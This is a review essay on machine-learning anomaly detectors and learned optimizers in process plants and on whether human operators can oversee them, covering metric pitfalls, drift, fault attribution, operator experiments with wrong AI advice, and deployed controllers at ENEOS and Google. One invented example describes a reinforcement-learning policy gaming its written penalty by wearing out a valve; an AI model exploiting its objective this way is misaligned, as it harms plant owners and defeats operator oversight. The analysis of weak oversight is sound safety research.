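Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random anomaly scores can earn a high point-adjusted F1. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, reproduced the problem on synthetic data, where random scores earned 0.891. The metric also ignores when an alarm comes. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) gives the example of a fault seven readings long, where flagging the first three readings or three later ones earns full recall either way. An alarm that comes after the product has gone off specification can therefore score as well as one that comes early enough to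 prevent it.

Researchers have since moved to stricter measures, and Lyu tested whether random scores could beat those as well. On six collections of data, mostly from outside industrial control, a single random run seldom scored close to a real detector. But researchers often run a model several times and report the best run. On affiliation F1, a popular replacement measure, the best of three random runs reached 90% of the best real detector's score on a quarter of the series in the main collection. Random runs mostly did not score well on measures based on the trade-off between precision and recall. A plant buying a detector should therefore ask how many runs the published score was chosen from.

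Ordinary accuracy can mislead just as badly. In *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026) describe their attempts at RWTH Aachen University to build one detector for both a plant's network traffic and its physical process. Their method needs labels such as "low" or "high", so they first sorted continuous readings like tank levels into bins. They compared several ways of drawing the bins and found that the best one depended on the measure they used to judge it. Bins based on quantiles, which put roughly equal numbers of readings in each, gave 77% accuracy but a recall of 0.00, meaning that the detector missed practically every abnormal reading in the test. Accuracy could still reach 77% because most readings are normal, and a detector that never raises an alarm is right about all of those.

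### When normal operation changes

A detector learns what was normal when engineers collected its training data, so it can raise false alarms when the plant later changes. *Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems* (Raman, Ahmed and Mathur, 2021) describes this happening after five years. The paper discusses city-scale plants, but most of its experiments used SWaT, which treats 5 gallons of water a minute. In the 2015 data, the level in one tank stayed between 800 and 1,000 mm. During a 2020 exercise, it ranged from 250 to 1,000 mm, and the detector raised alarms although nothing was wrong with the tank. An inlet valve had also slowed with age, from 7–9 seconds per movement to 12–15, which set off more false alarms. A maintenance engineer might be glad to know about the slow valve, but an operator would see an anomaly alert on a process that was working.

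Raman and colleagues also report that 35% to 64% of alerts were false for four common algorithms that learn without labelled attacks. The test data contain far more abnormal events than a working plant does. If these events were a hundred times rarer and nothing else changed, about 98% of the alerts from even the best of the four would be false. A fifth model, trained on labelled attacks, caught more than 99.9% of the known ones without a false alarm, but it could not detect kinds of attack that were missing from its training data.

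The largest effect of drift appears in *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers rescored the errors of five detectors on a common scale that gives more weight to deviations in usually steady readings. They set each threshold so that 1% of normal training readings would exceed it. On later normal readings from SWaT, a water testbed, four of the five detectors flagged 78% to 80%. An operator would have had an alarm on for most of the day while the plant ran normally, and would sensibly have ignored it. The fifth detector, GeCo, which automatically derives a model of the process from normal operation, flagged only 1.3% of normal readings and still caught 69% of the abnormal ones. It was much worse at ranking abnormal readings on data from a second water testbed.

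Regularly updating a detector's alarm threshold can reduce false alarms but also hide real faults. Shi and colleagues tried resetting the threshold every hour from a recent 12-hour window. False flags for the four detectors fell to between 2% and 10% of normal readings, but the share of abnormal readings they caught fell from above 93% to between 1% and 71%. SWaT's test data contain one attack that lasts about ten hours, and the threshold shifted until readings from the attack counted as normal. An operator would see the alarm clear while the fault was still there, which is arguably worse than no alarm because the operator could think the fault was over.

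Shi and colleagues also updated the model of normal errors itself, with a guard that paused updates whenever alarms were frequent. They measured the results by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal reading scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The guard raised one detector's AUC from 0.709 with unguarded updates to 0.920, but made no difference to another's. GeCo, which had not needed an update, fell from 0.887 to 0.518 when it was updated.

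Knowing when to update a detector can therefore improve its performance considerably. Across 15 pairings of detector and dataset, never updating gave an average AUC of 0.751, always updating gave 0.759, and updating only where a screening test recommended it gave 0.809. However, the screening test used each complete recording, which isn't available while a plant is running. When Shi and colleagues tried the test on recordings from a batch distillation plant, updates improved results in only 5 of the 17 cases where it recommended them.

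Changes outside the process can set off alarms too. Sobonski and Roedig (2024), in *Comparison of industrial control system anomaly detection methods*, modelled production in an autoclave and found that simple detectors did very well but shifting environmental conditions were a significant challenge. Lenz and colleagues simulated a plant network and replaced its cables with a disturbed wireless link. On one link, the average gap between messages stayed at 46 milliseconds, but the spread of the gaps quadrupled. A detector that relies on regular timing can't distinguish this from an attack.

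Lenz and colleagues also tried a large language model as a detector, hoping to avoid manual tuning. Monitoring all of SWaT needed more memory than their 96-gigabyte machine had. When they gave the model one stage at a time, it raised alerts almost constantly in every stage but one, and they could not work out why it raised any of the alerts.

### Which sensor is at fault?

When an alarm covers the whole plant, the operator has to find the cause among dozens or hundreds of readings. Attribution methods, which rank the readings by how much each contributed to the alarm, are meant to shorten this search. The simplest method puts the reading with the largest error first. Earlier studies reported good results with it, but one checked ten attacks and another only two.

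Fung and colleagues used 156 falsified sensors and actuators, taken from two water testbeds and the Tennessee Eastman simulator. For each case that a detector caught, they ranked the readings by error at the moment of the alarm:

| Detector | Culprit ranked first | Culprit in the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model of each reading | 8% | 35% |
| PASAD, a statistical method | 18% | 47% |
| Convolutional neural network | 39% | 68% |
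| GRU neural network | 30% | 72% |
| LSTM neural network | 24% | 66% |

The best detector in the table ranked the wrong reading first about six times in ten. The first two detectors did worst, probably because they model each reading separately. When one instrument goes wrong and the rest of the plant reacts, they cannot connect the reaction with its cause.

More elaborate methods, such as SHAP, estimate how much each input influenced the model's output, but at the moment of the alarm they were generally no more accurate than the simple ranking. Timing causes much of the difficulty. If the alarm comes at once, the 50 readings the model uses are mostly from before the fault. If it comes late, the disturbance has spread and many of the plant's readings look abnormal. When Fung and colleagues gave the methods a window that began exactly when the fault did, accuracy improved a lot. With one method,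 LEMNA, the source of the fault moved from about a quarter of the way down the list, on average, to about a tenth.

Nobody in a control room knows when a fault began, so this improvement mainly helps engineers who study the recordings afterwards. For live use, Fung and colleagues got the best results by combining three rankings and waiting 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. Two-position devices, such as valves that are either open or shut, remained hard to identify even with perfect timing.

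On a distillation column, an operator might see steam flow at the top of the list, followed by two tray temperatures, with the faulty thermocouple in ninth place. The readings above it are all unusual because the controller has been responding to the thermocouple. An operator who checks the steam valve first will find it working properly and may conclude that the alarm was false. This example doesn't show whether people do better with such a list than without one.

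### Learned controllers and optimizers

Comparable failure rates for learned controllers are scarce, partly because few have run on physical equipment, as Lawrence and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. We can still work out how these controllers go wrong from how they choose their settings. The figures in the following examples are invented.

Suppose an optimizer has learned that each 1% cut in reflux raises the impurity of the top product by 0.02 percentage points. Impurity is now 0.40% and the limit is 0.50%, so the optimizer cuts reflux by 4% and predicts 0.48%. But some trays have fouled since the training data were collected, and each 1% cut now adds 0.04 points. Impurity actually rises to 0.56%, above the limit. A soft sensor trained on the same old data would also show 0.48%, so the operator would see two matching but wrong figures until the next laboratory sample.

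Conditions absent from training cause a different problem, because a neural network returns a setting for any input, however strange. Operators avoid dangerous settings, so plant records contain little about what happens there. An optimizer may still search those settings and recommend the one with the highest predicted profit, which favours settings whose profit the model overestimates. If ten settings are equally good and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, the highest predicted profit will exceed the true profit by about 1.5 standard deviations of the error on average. The operator's screen would show an ordinary-looking setting with an unusually high predicted profit, which is a reason for suspicion.

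Reinforcement learning trains a policy to minimize the penalty its designers write down. If the penalty counts steam and off-specification product but not wear on the valves, a policy that moves the steam valve every minute to save 1% of the steam will score better than one that leaves the valve alone. The screen shows steam use falling and every reading within limits, and the valve fails some months later. An experienced operator might object to the movement and hold the valve still. Steam use would then rise, and the plant would record the override as rejecting a correct output.

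Much of the money an optimizer saves comes from running closer to the limits. If a tray must stay below 120 °C and its temperature fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1 °C, an operator's target of 115 °C will almost never lead to a violation, while an optimizer's target of 119 °C will lead to one about 16% of the time. The higher target also leaves the operator less time to react. If a disturbance heats the tray by half a degree a minute, a 5-degree margin lasts ten minutes and a 1-degree margin lasts two, about as long as it takes to open and read a few trends. When the process is calm, the screen shows a steady line below the limit at either target.

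A bad sensor can use up the safety margin unnoticed. If the thermocouple reads 3 degrees low, an operator who aims for 115 °C is really running the tray at 118 °C, which is still below the 120 °C limit. A controller that holds the reading at 120 °C is running the tray at 123 °C, which is over the limit. The sensor error becomes dangerous because the optimizer removed the 5-degree margin that used to cover it, not because the controller uses learning. An ordinary PID loop with the same setpoint would also run the tray at 123 °C.

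The screen shows 120 °C, but the thermocouple reads 3 degrees low and the tray is at 123 °C. The high-temperature alarm stays silent because it uses the same thermocouple. The neighbouring trays, the pressure and the steam flow would all be slightly too high for a tray at 120 °C, and an anomaly detector might detect the mismatch if it had been trained on data recorded before the thermocouple went wrong. If engineers had retrained it on the last few months of data, it would treat the error as normal. A safety interlock with its own sensor, set to cut the steam at 125 °C, would still work. But the tray is now 2 degrees from a shutdown instead of 7, and the shutdown could be the first sign of a problem on the operator's screen.

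## Experiments with people running simulated plants

Tests on recorded data can show that a detector missed a fault, but not whether an operator would have caught it anyway. To find out, researchers have people run a simulated plant, give some of them an automated aid, and then introduce a fault. They can give everyone the same fault and log every action. They can also make the aid wrong on purpose, which managers of a real plant would not allow.

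### A formaldehyde plant with an AI adviser

Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested an aid built partly with machine learning on a simulated plant that makes 10,000 kg of formaldehyde solution an hour from methanol and air. The plant had 80 possible alarms, including some irrelevant ones, and the screen had a written procedure for each. About half of the participants also had a box that named the fault and suggested what to do.

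Two models produce the suggestions. The first, a dynamic influence diagram, is a network of probabilities that connects the plant's readings with possible faults, the operator's options and the cost of accidents. The researchers built it mainly from physical equations, so this part was not learned from data. It detects a fault by calculating how badly the readings fit together:

conflict = log( P(reading 1) × P(reading 2) × … ÷ P(all readings together) )

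A positive result means that the readings occur together less often than they would if they were unrelated. In an invented example, the nitrogen supply to a tank is on automatic 90% of the time and the flow is low 5% of the time. If unrelated, they would coincide 4.5% of the time. But automatic control normally keeps the flow up, so in the model they coincide only 0.5% of the time. The ratio of 4.5% to 0.5% is 9, and the conflict is positive. The program then tests possible faults. A failed control valve would explain a low flow in automatic mode, so adding it makes the conflict negative, and the box displays that fault.

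To choose a response, the diagram adds up the possible outcomes of each action, weighted by their probability:

value of an action = Σ (value of outcome × probability of outcome)

The diagram counts a tank explosion as a loss of about $1 million. It projects ten minutes ahead in one-minute steps and selects the action with the highest value. It handles numbers only in ranges, so it might recommend a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 m³/h. A reinforcement learning agent then proposes an exact figure, such as 5.6 m³/h. The box shows that figure only if it is within the range, and otherwise shows the range alone.

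This is a sensible way to contain a policy that nobody can inspect. But it doesn't protect against a faulty pressure gauge, which would give both models wrong readings.

Each participant worked through three scenarios. In the first, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails and nitrogen stops flowing in. The pressure drops, which could make the tank implode, and the participant has to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply fails. The participant has to switch to a backup that takes two minutes to start, and slow a pump in the meantime so that the pressure falls less quickly. In the third, the temperature control in the heat recovery section fails. Adjusting the cooling water doesn't help, so the participant calls a supervisor, who sends someone out to the equipment. Until the repair is done, the participant has to keep the reactor from overheating.

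The 48 volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering. Of these, 23 worked without the aid and 25 with it.

### Faster reactions, similar outcomes

Mietkiewicz and colleagues timed the first action, usually switching a valve from automatic to manual, and the correction, such as setting that valve to the right value. The averages below, in seconds, come from 21 people in each group:

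| Scenario | First action, no aid | First action, with aid | Correction, no aid | Correction, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen supply fails | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Heat recovery control fails | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

The aided group was faster in all six comparisons, but only three of the differences were statistically significant: the time to first action in the first two scenarios and the time to correction in the second. Neither difference was significant in the hardest scenario. The aided group's times also varied widely. In the first scenario they had a mean of 107 seconds and a standard deviation of 131, so some participants must have acted almost at once while others took several minutes.

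Some of the time saved may have come from earlier warning rather than better decisions. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) report in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* that the decision-support box could show the cause of a failure before the alarm sounded. An earlier alarm without advice might have saved some of the same time.

Abbas and colleagues also looked at whether the plant ended in a safe state, got air into the tank, shut down or overheated its reactor. These outcomes were nearly the same in both groups. This is disappointing for the aid, because plants buy one to prevent shutdowns and accidents, and faster clicks are useful only if they help with that.

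The third scenario suggests why the speed didn't help more. As more alarms came in, the aided participants became less accurate and reported a higher workload. The agent's recommended cooling temperature also kept changing, and participants had trouble following it precisely. They were copying a changing number from one box to another, the kind of relaying that Bainbridge thought a machine could do better. Abbas and colleagues suggest either letting the system make the adjustments itself or having the person handle the upset manually.

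Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the aid reduced workload, but their evidence is weak. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, which has six ratings and an overall score. The aided group reported less frustration, but the groups did not differ significantly in mental demand, time pressure, effort or the overall score. Seven independent comparisons have a 30% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck.

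A later analysis, *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), used body measurements instead. Aided participants' pupils were 5% to 9% smaller during critical alarms, but pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly between the groups. Because pupils widen with mental effort, Mietkiewicz and colleagues interpret the result as a lower mental load. That may be right, but pupils would also be smaller in someone who had stopped thinking about the problem. Pupils also respond to light, which could affect the result if the aided group was looking at a different part of the screens.

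### What participants knew and what they thought they knew

Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what the process is doing, why, and what it will do next. The researchers measured it by asking participants during each scenario about the plant's present state, what would happen next and what they were doing about it. After each scenario, participants also rated their own awareness on a questionnaire.

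On the live questions, participants with the aid scored lower overall and on monitoring and intervention, while the gap on planning was smaller and not significant. On the questionnaire, none of the ten ratings differed significantly between the groups. So the aided participants seemed to know less about the plant but did not report knowing less.

If this gap is real, it is more worrying than the lower scores, because operators who don't realise they have lost track have no reason to go back to the trends or ask a colleague. A plant that surveys its operators about whether they still feel in touch with the process could get reassuring answers from people who have lost track of it.

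Mietkiewicz and colleagues suspect over-reliance, because people who work through the ordinary procedures take longer but understand more. This is plausible because an ordinary procedure starts with troubleshooting, whereas the box goes straight to the actions. In Abbas and colleagues' eye-tracking data, aided participants also looked at the suggestions more than at the procedures.

However, the two groups got the live questions at different times. Participants with the AI aid got them right after specific actions, while the others got them at set times, mainly in the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Experiment data*). Someone who has just entered a new setting may be busy watching its effect, or may understand the plant better than at any other time. The difference in timing could therefore have made the loss of awareness look larger or smaller than it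 was.

The questionnaire result is uncertain too. With about 24 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, around 0.8 standard deviations. The aided participants may have noticed a modest loss of awareness that the questionnaire could not detect with groups this small.

Within the aided group, people who accepted more of the suggestions tended to score higher on the live questions. Over-reliance would predict the opposite, although this is a correlation among about two dozen people. The abstract of Abbas and colleagues' paper reports increased awareness, but its results section reports a decrease.

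All of these papers describe one experiment, so agreement among them is not replication. The full dataset covers 92 students in four groups, two of which were used to compare alarm lists and paper procedures. The AI comparison uses the other two groups, and the analyses' samples of 48, 47, 42 and 41 people are overlapping selections from those two.

### An experiment without wrong advice

The formaldehyde experiment's main weakness as a test of oversight is that nobody planned for the aid to be wrong. The researchers designed the aid around the faults they were going to cause. They considered a model of the whole process infeasible for the third scenario, so they built a smaller one for that scenario alone. Abbas and colleagues then treated the agent's suggestions as optimal and counted any departure from them as an error.

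Under that scoring, a participant with perfect judgment and one who accepts everything without reading it get the same mark. We can learn something from the experiment about how people use good advice, but not how often they override wrong outputs.

Abbas and colleagues also used the same data to predict which participants would fail. They fitted a hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from a sequence of observations, to the process readings, alarms and mouse actions. It identified failures in the third scenario with 95.8% accuracy. They suggest that such a model could warn an operator or offer to take over. But they tuned it on data from this one experiment, so the figure is a poor guide to its performance with other operators, other faults or an aid that was itself mistaken.

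### When the diagnosis is wrong

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) made the aid give wrong advice. Engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule, which controlled oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically until a valve leaked or a sensor failed. The students then had to identify the fault, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took. As side tasks, they recorded carbon dioxide every minute and clicked on an icon whenever it appeared.

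The aid followed a script rather than a model trained on data. That probably mattered little to the students, since a diagnosis in a text box looks the same either way. It matters more that they could check the diagnoses more easily than an operator can check a soft sensor. Each fault had its own symptoms, and a student could confirm or refute most diagnoses by opening two to four readings.

The first experiment had 56 participants in four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid throughout. The second group's aid diagnosed faults, the third's also listed actions to take, and the fourth's also carried out those actions once the participant confirmed them. Everyone worked manually for the first 40 minutes. The aided groups then had two hours with their aid, followed by another 40 minutes without it. The aid was right about 18 faults in a row and wrong about the 19th. The researchers had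 told participants that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses.

| What the aid provided | Average time to identify a fault | Average time oxygen was out of range | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 28.3 s | 143 s | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 28.5 s | 138 s | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, actions and execution | 20.9 s | 103 s | 5 of 14 |

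Across the three versions of the aid, 18 of 42 people followed the wrong diagnosis. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to diagnose. The differences between the three versions could easily be due to chance, but groups of 14 are too small to show that the degree of automation makes no difference.

We can use these results to estimate how often participants overrode the aid when it was wrong and when it was right. They rejected the wrong diagnosis 57% of the time. With the aid they got nearly 100% of the other faults right, so they must rarely have rejected a correct diagnosis. This is far better than approving diagnoses at random, but 57% is well below the 93% who diagnosed the fault correctly when they had to do it themselves.

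Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how often it is wrong. Without an aid, participants diagnosed about 91% of ordinary faults correctly. The aid therefore added 9 percentage points when it was right and took away 36 when it was wrong. If *p* is the share of wrong diagnoses, the two effects cancel out when

9 × (1 − *p*) = 36 × *p*, or *p* = 0.2

By this rough calculation, the aid increases the number of correct diagnoses as long as it is wrong less than one time in five. People would probably be more careful with an aid that failed that often, and the calculation doesn't account for how serious each mistake is. Still, a plant could truthfully report that its operators do better with the model than without it, even if they miss four in ten of its errors.

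With the most automated version, less checking can also look like efficiency. All three versions gave the same diagnosis, but people whose aid would do the rest of the work confirmed it about seven seconds sooner. They spent less time checking, and for the most complicated faults they tended to skip the test that required them to change a setting and watch the result. Manzey and colleagues mention an earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues in which the most automated aid acted on its own after a fixed interval unless the participant vetoed it. People spent more time cross-checking that version, possibly because confirming quickly had no benefit.

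When participants went back to manual work, those who had carried out the actions themselves kept the oxygen in range better than in their first 40 minutes, as expected after practice. Those whose aid had carried out the actions for them did slightly worse than when they started. No group got worse at diagnosis, perhaps because everyone had kept checking diagnoses. This supports a narrow version of Bainbridge's argument about fading skills, in which people lose only the skills that the machine takes over. The effect was weak, but it appeared after only two hours. Manzey and colleagues point out that in real work it would have months or years to develop.

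### Opening the right reading and missing it

Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 did so even though they had opened every reading they needed to refute it. The software could track this because each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds.

Participants who caught the aid's wrong diagnosis spent more time than usual on each reading that contradicted it. Participants who missed the error spent the same time on the readings as they did when the aid was right.

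In a second experiment, with 88 students and the most automated version of the aid, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each person had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Eleven people accepted it. Six of them had not checked everything. The other five had, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. The fifth person knew the readings contradicted the aid, followed it anyway, and couldn't clearly explain why. Of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

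Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It is a problem for any plant that hopes to document oversight with computer logs. A log might show that the operator opened the right three trends before approving a setting, but 11 of the 18 people in the first experiment would have passed that test without noticing the result. Requiring operators to open certain screens before they approve would not have helped those 11 either. The agents' supervisors in *Looks Fine to Me* had a different problem, because they failed to run the check that mattered.

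### Meeting an earlier failure

The second experiment was also a test of whether people become more careful after seeing the aid fail. Half of the participants got a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session. The researchers also varied how many correct diagnoses came before the final wrong one. The table gives the number of people who followed that last one:

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
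|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

People rejected the wrong diagnosis 80% of the time (35 of 44) without experience of an earlier failure and 95% of the time (42 of 44) with it. The number of correct diagnoses between the earlier failure and the wrong diagnosis made no significant difference.

In the groups that worked the longest, people who had seen an early failure trusted the aid much less at first, and their ratings took roughly 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But they went on checking, and opened 97% of the necessary readings over the whole session, compared with 92% for people who had not seen a failure.

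One failure in this experiment reduced trust for about an hour and left a useful habit, despite Bainbridge's worry about deliberate failures. That is a good argument for showing operators a few wrong recommendations in simulator training. How long the habit would last is less clear, because the longest session ran for two hours. The result also depends on a difference of seven people.

The experiments also don't provide a typical error rate that can be applied to a real control room. With the same version of the aid, 36% of people followed the first wrong diagnosis it gave them in the first experiment, and 20% did in the second. In two earlier studies with a similar task, which Manzey and colleagues summarise, the figures were 21% and 75%. The results vary too much between groups of students on nearly the same simulator for any one of them to be quoted as the rate for refinery operators.

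### Students, short sessions and a year of use

An experienced operator might do better than these students, because someone who has watched a tank for ten years knows how its pressure should move and may sense that a diagnosis is wrong before checking any trends. Abbas and colleagues examined six aided participants individually. The one most familiar with industry relied on the written procedures, and the one least familiar relied on the AI. But this comparison involves only two people, and the one who relied on the procedures failed the task.

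Experience doesn't guarantee that people will reject bad advice, though. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which professional pilots dealt with simulated ice on their aircraft, a problem that could have killed them in a real flight. Correct advice helped the pilots, but they did worse with incorrect advice than with none, even though they could feel that the aircraft's behavior didn't match the advice.

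The simulated plants were also much busier than real ones. In the life-support experiment a fault occurred about every seven minutes, so participants were alert and expected trouble. They knew that researchers were watching and had just been told to check the aid. A console operator on a quiet night has none of these prompts, which suggests that real oversight is worse than in the laboratory. But the students had only a few hours to learn the plant and nothing at stake if it failed, which suggests the opposite. We cannot tell from the experiments which effect is larger.

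Time is a more basic limitation. Each formaldehyde scenario lasted 15 to 18 minutes, so participants used the aid for less than an hour in total. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that trials elsewhere also often neglect the effects of repeated use. Of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, only 51 dealt with the possibility that people change their behaviour as they use the algorithm.

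They define four effects that a trial could measure. Imagine four groups of operators in the same month, a year after a plant installs an aid, with these invented results:

| Operators | Upsets handled correctly, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Never had the aid | 80 |
| Get it today for the first time | 90 |
| Have used it all year | 75 |
| Used it all year and lose it today | 70 |

The immediate effect compares first-time users with people who never had the aid, and is 90 − 80 = +10. The habituation effect compares year-long users with first-time users, and is 75 − 90 = −15. Adding these gives the global effect, −5, which is the actual overall change at the plant. The skilling effect compares users whose aid has been removed with people who never had it, and is 70 − 80 = −10. In this example, an afternoon's trial would show a benefit of 10 and lead to a recommendation for an aid that does harm within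 a year.

The formaldehyde experiment measured something close to the immediate effect. It never took the aid away from participants, so it could not measure a skilling effect. Manzey and colleagues came closer to measuring one by returning participants to manual control, though after two hours rather than a year. Their comparison of 5 with 20 correct diagnoses was a small test of habituation. It found no sign that people became more careless, but two hours gave them little time to do so.

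Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial to separate the effects. Some people always have the aid, some never do, some start using it at staggered dates and others stop at staggered dates. The trial needs at least two people per time period, so one with twelve monthly periods would need at least 24 operators, and many more for precise estimates. Randomly showing or hiding the aid for each decision gives biased results if earlier exposure affects later decisions. Simply comparing people with and without the aid can estimate the global effect but not the other three.

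The staggered trial would be difficult to run in a plant. Wang and Baiocchi assume that one person's decisions don't depend on whether a colleague has the aid, but at every shift change the incoming operator inherits whatever settings the last one approved. They also assume that the algorithm stays fixed. Engineers retrain plant models to keep up with drift, so operators could end the year with a different aid from the one they started with.

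## What deployed optimizers show about operator approval

Laboratory sessions last a few hours, but some companies have used learned optimizers for years, with operators who know the equipment and have to live with the results. However, the companies choose what to publish, and it is mostly savings. To interpret an override rate, readers would also need a record of what operators rejected and whether they were right.

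### Six months of typing in the settings

ENEOS Materials' synthetic rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, has a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for the rubber, using waste heat topped up with steam. The operators wanted to use as much waste heat as possible without upsetting the liquid level, which shifted whenever rain or snow changed the outdoor temperature. Neither PID loops nor MPC could do this. Operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

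That article reports a 2026 talk by ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura at a customer conference held by Yokogawa, which supplied the learned controller. Yokogawa also sponsored the coverage. The other accounts of the project come from Yokogawa's website, and two of them are joint releases with the plant's owner.

The project began in August 2020 with a government subsidy for industrial safety. Engineers built a simulator of the column and trained a reinforcement learning controller on it. According to Yokogawa (2022), the team then compared the controller with past operating data, checking its stability and how it responded to problems. Next, they tried it on live data to see whether the product stayed within specification and veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If they found its behaviour hard to explain, they went back to training.

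For the next six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. If the recommendations came at the old pace of one every 15 minutes, operators reviewed about 17,000 of them.

These operators were probably as qualified to judge a model as operators ever will be. They had set the same two valves by hand for years, so their skills were fresh and they had their own idea of the right setting. ENEOS could have asked them to write down that setting before they saw the controller's, as researchers do. None of the published accounts includes a count of rejected recommendations or an assessment of the rejections. Sakura claims that the long review reduced the risk and helped operators "understand and trust the model". That may well be true, but operators' trust in a good model isn't evidence that they were still checking it.

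Manual entry also introduces typing errors. Krebsbach and Musliner (2003), in *Plant + Control System + Human*, describe a refinery operator who enters "99" instead of "9" for a valve opening. The DCS applies the value immediately, and the disturbance can last for hours even if the operator corrects the entry at once. A bad result during manual entry could therefore come from the model or from a typing error.

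On 17 January 2022 the controller began moving the valves itself. It ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. Written rules limited its moves, the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop it and return to ordinary DCS operation. ENEOS formally adopted it in 2023. By the time of Sakura's talk it had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, and he said it had had no model-related problems.

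The companies also report a 40% cut in steam use. Yokogawa (2023) explains in a footnote that this is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be only part of what the column consumes. If a column used 10 tonnes of steam an hour, including 3 to maintain the level, a 40% cut would save 1.2 tonnes, or 12% of the total. That saving is still worth having, but the figure comes from a before-and-after comparison by the two companies, which both wanted the project to succeed.

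### Asking permission to stop

Operators who have the option to stop an AI may not feel free to use it. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls getting several calls during the 35 days from operators asking if it was OK to stop the AI. They were nervous because it did things with the valves that they hadn't thought of.

Nobody took over during the run, so all of those calls must have ended with the controller still running. The callers may have been mistaken, and it is useful for a manager to talk an operator out of a needless stop. But these operators apparently did not feel free to stop the controller without asking. A stop would also have ended the continuous run that both companies were trying to demonstrate. If the level had been rising fast, the phone call would have used up time the operator needed.

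Plant staff are no longer nervous about the controller. They now put its reliability at "100%" and say they learn from its valve movements, some of which no human would think of. This leaves an operator with little basis for an override. After four good years, an unusual movement is probably a good one, and the operator cannot tell whether it is a mistake until the level responds.

The fallback is also weaker than it sounds. Returning this column to ordinary DCS operation means a person has to adjust two valves every 15 minutes, as before, whereas PID loops or MPC would take over on most columns. A practitioner quoted in Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* said that operators "easily and quickly lose the feeling" for how far to move things when MPC is out of service. The ENEOS operators may have lost that feeling over four years, and the company cited the retirement of experienced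 staff as one reason for the project. Startups after maintenance may give them some practice, but the published accounts don't mention any drills.

ENEOS used operator approval for a fixed period to test the model. It relies on limits, alarms and interlocks for lasting protection, and Sakura stressed that the model was never "the only safety barrier". This division is sensible because people can reasonably be asked to pay close attention for six months, but not for ten years.

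Such a test covers only the version tested, though. Yokogawa describes a new version of the control model, based on experience with the earlier one, that started in April 2022, less than two months after the 35-day run ended. The new version is very unlikely to have had its own six months of manual entry. The 2023 release seems to conflict with this account, because it lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after changes made during a maintenance shutdown. If there was a new version, the operators' six months of approvals applied to the earlier one.

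### Google's operators ask to stop approving

Google also moved from recommendations to direct control, but for a different reason. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018), an insider account from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, describes a system the two built in 2016 to recommend settings for cooling data centres. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. They said the system had taught them some better practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but required too much effort and supervision. They asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

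So approval ended because it was tedious, rather than because the operators had reviewed thousands of settings and found nothing wrong. The published account has no figures on what they rejected. The complaint is understandable, since reviews would fill 40% of a shift if a recommendation arrived every five minutes and took two minutes to review properly.

By 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against limits the operators had defined. The local control system then checked the chosen action against its own limits. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the site would return to its ordinary rules.

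Google first limited the system to a narrower range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety. Even so, the improvement in energy per unit of cooling rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Weather may explain part of the rise, since one operator praised how the system used winter conditions to make colder water.

Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls Google's 2016 figure of up to 40% less cooling energy the industry's best-known benchmark. It also warns that such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another data centre can save.

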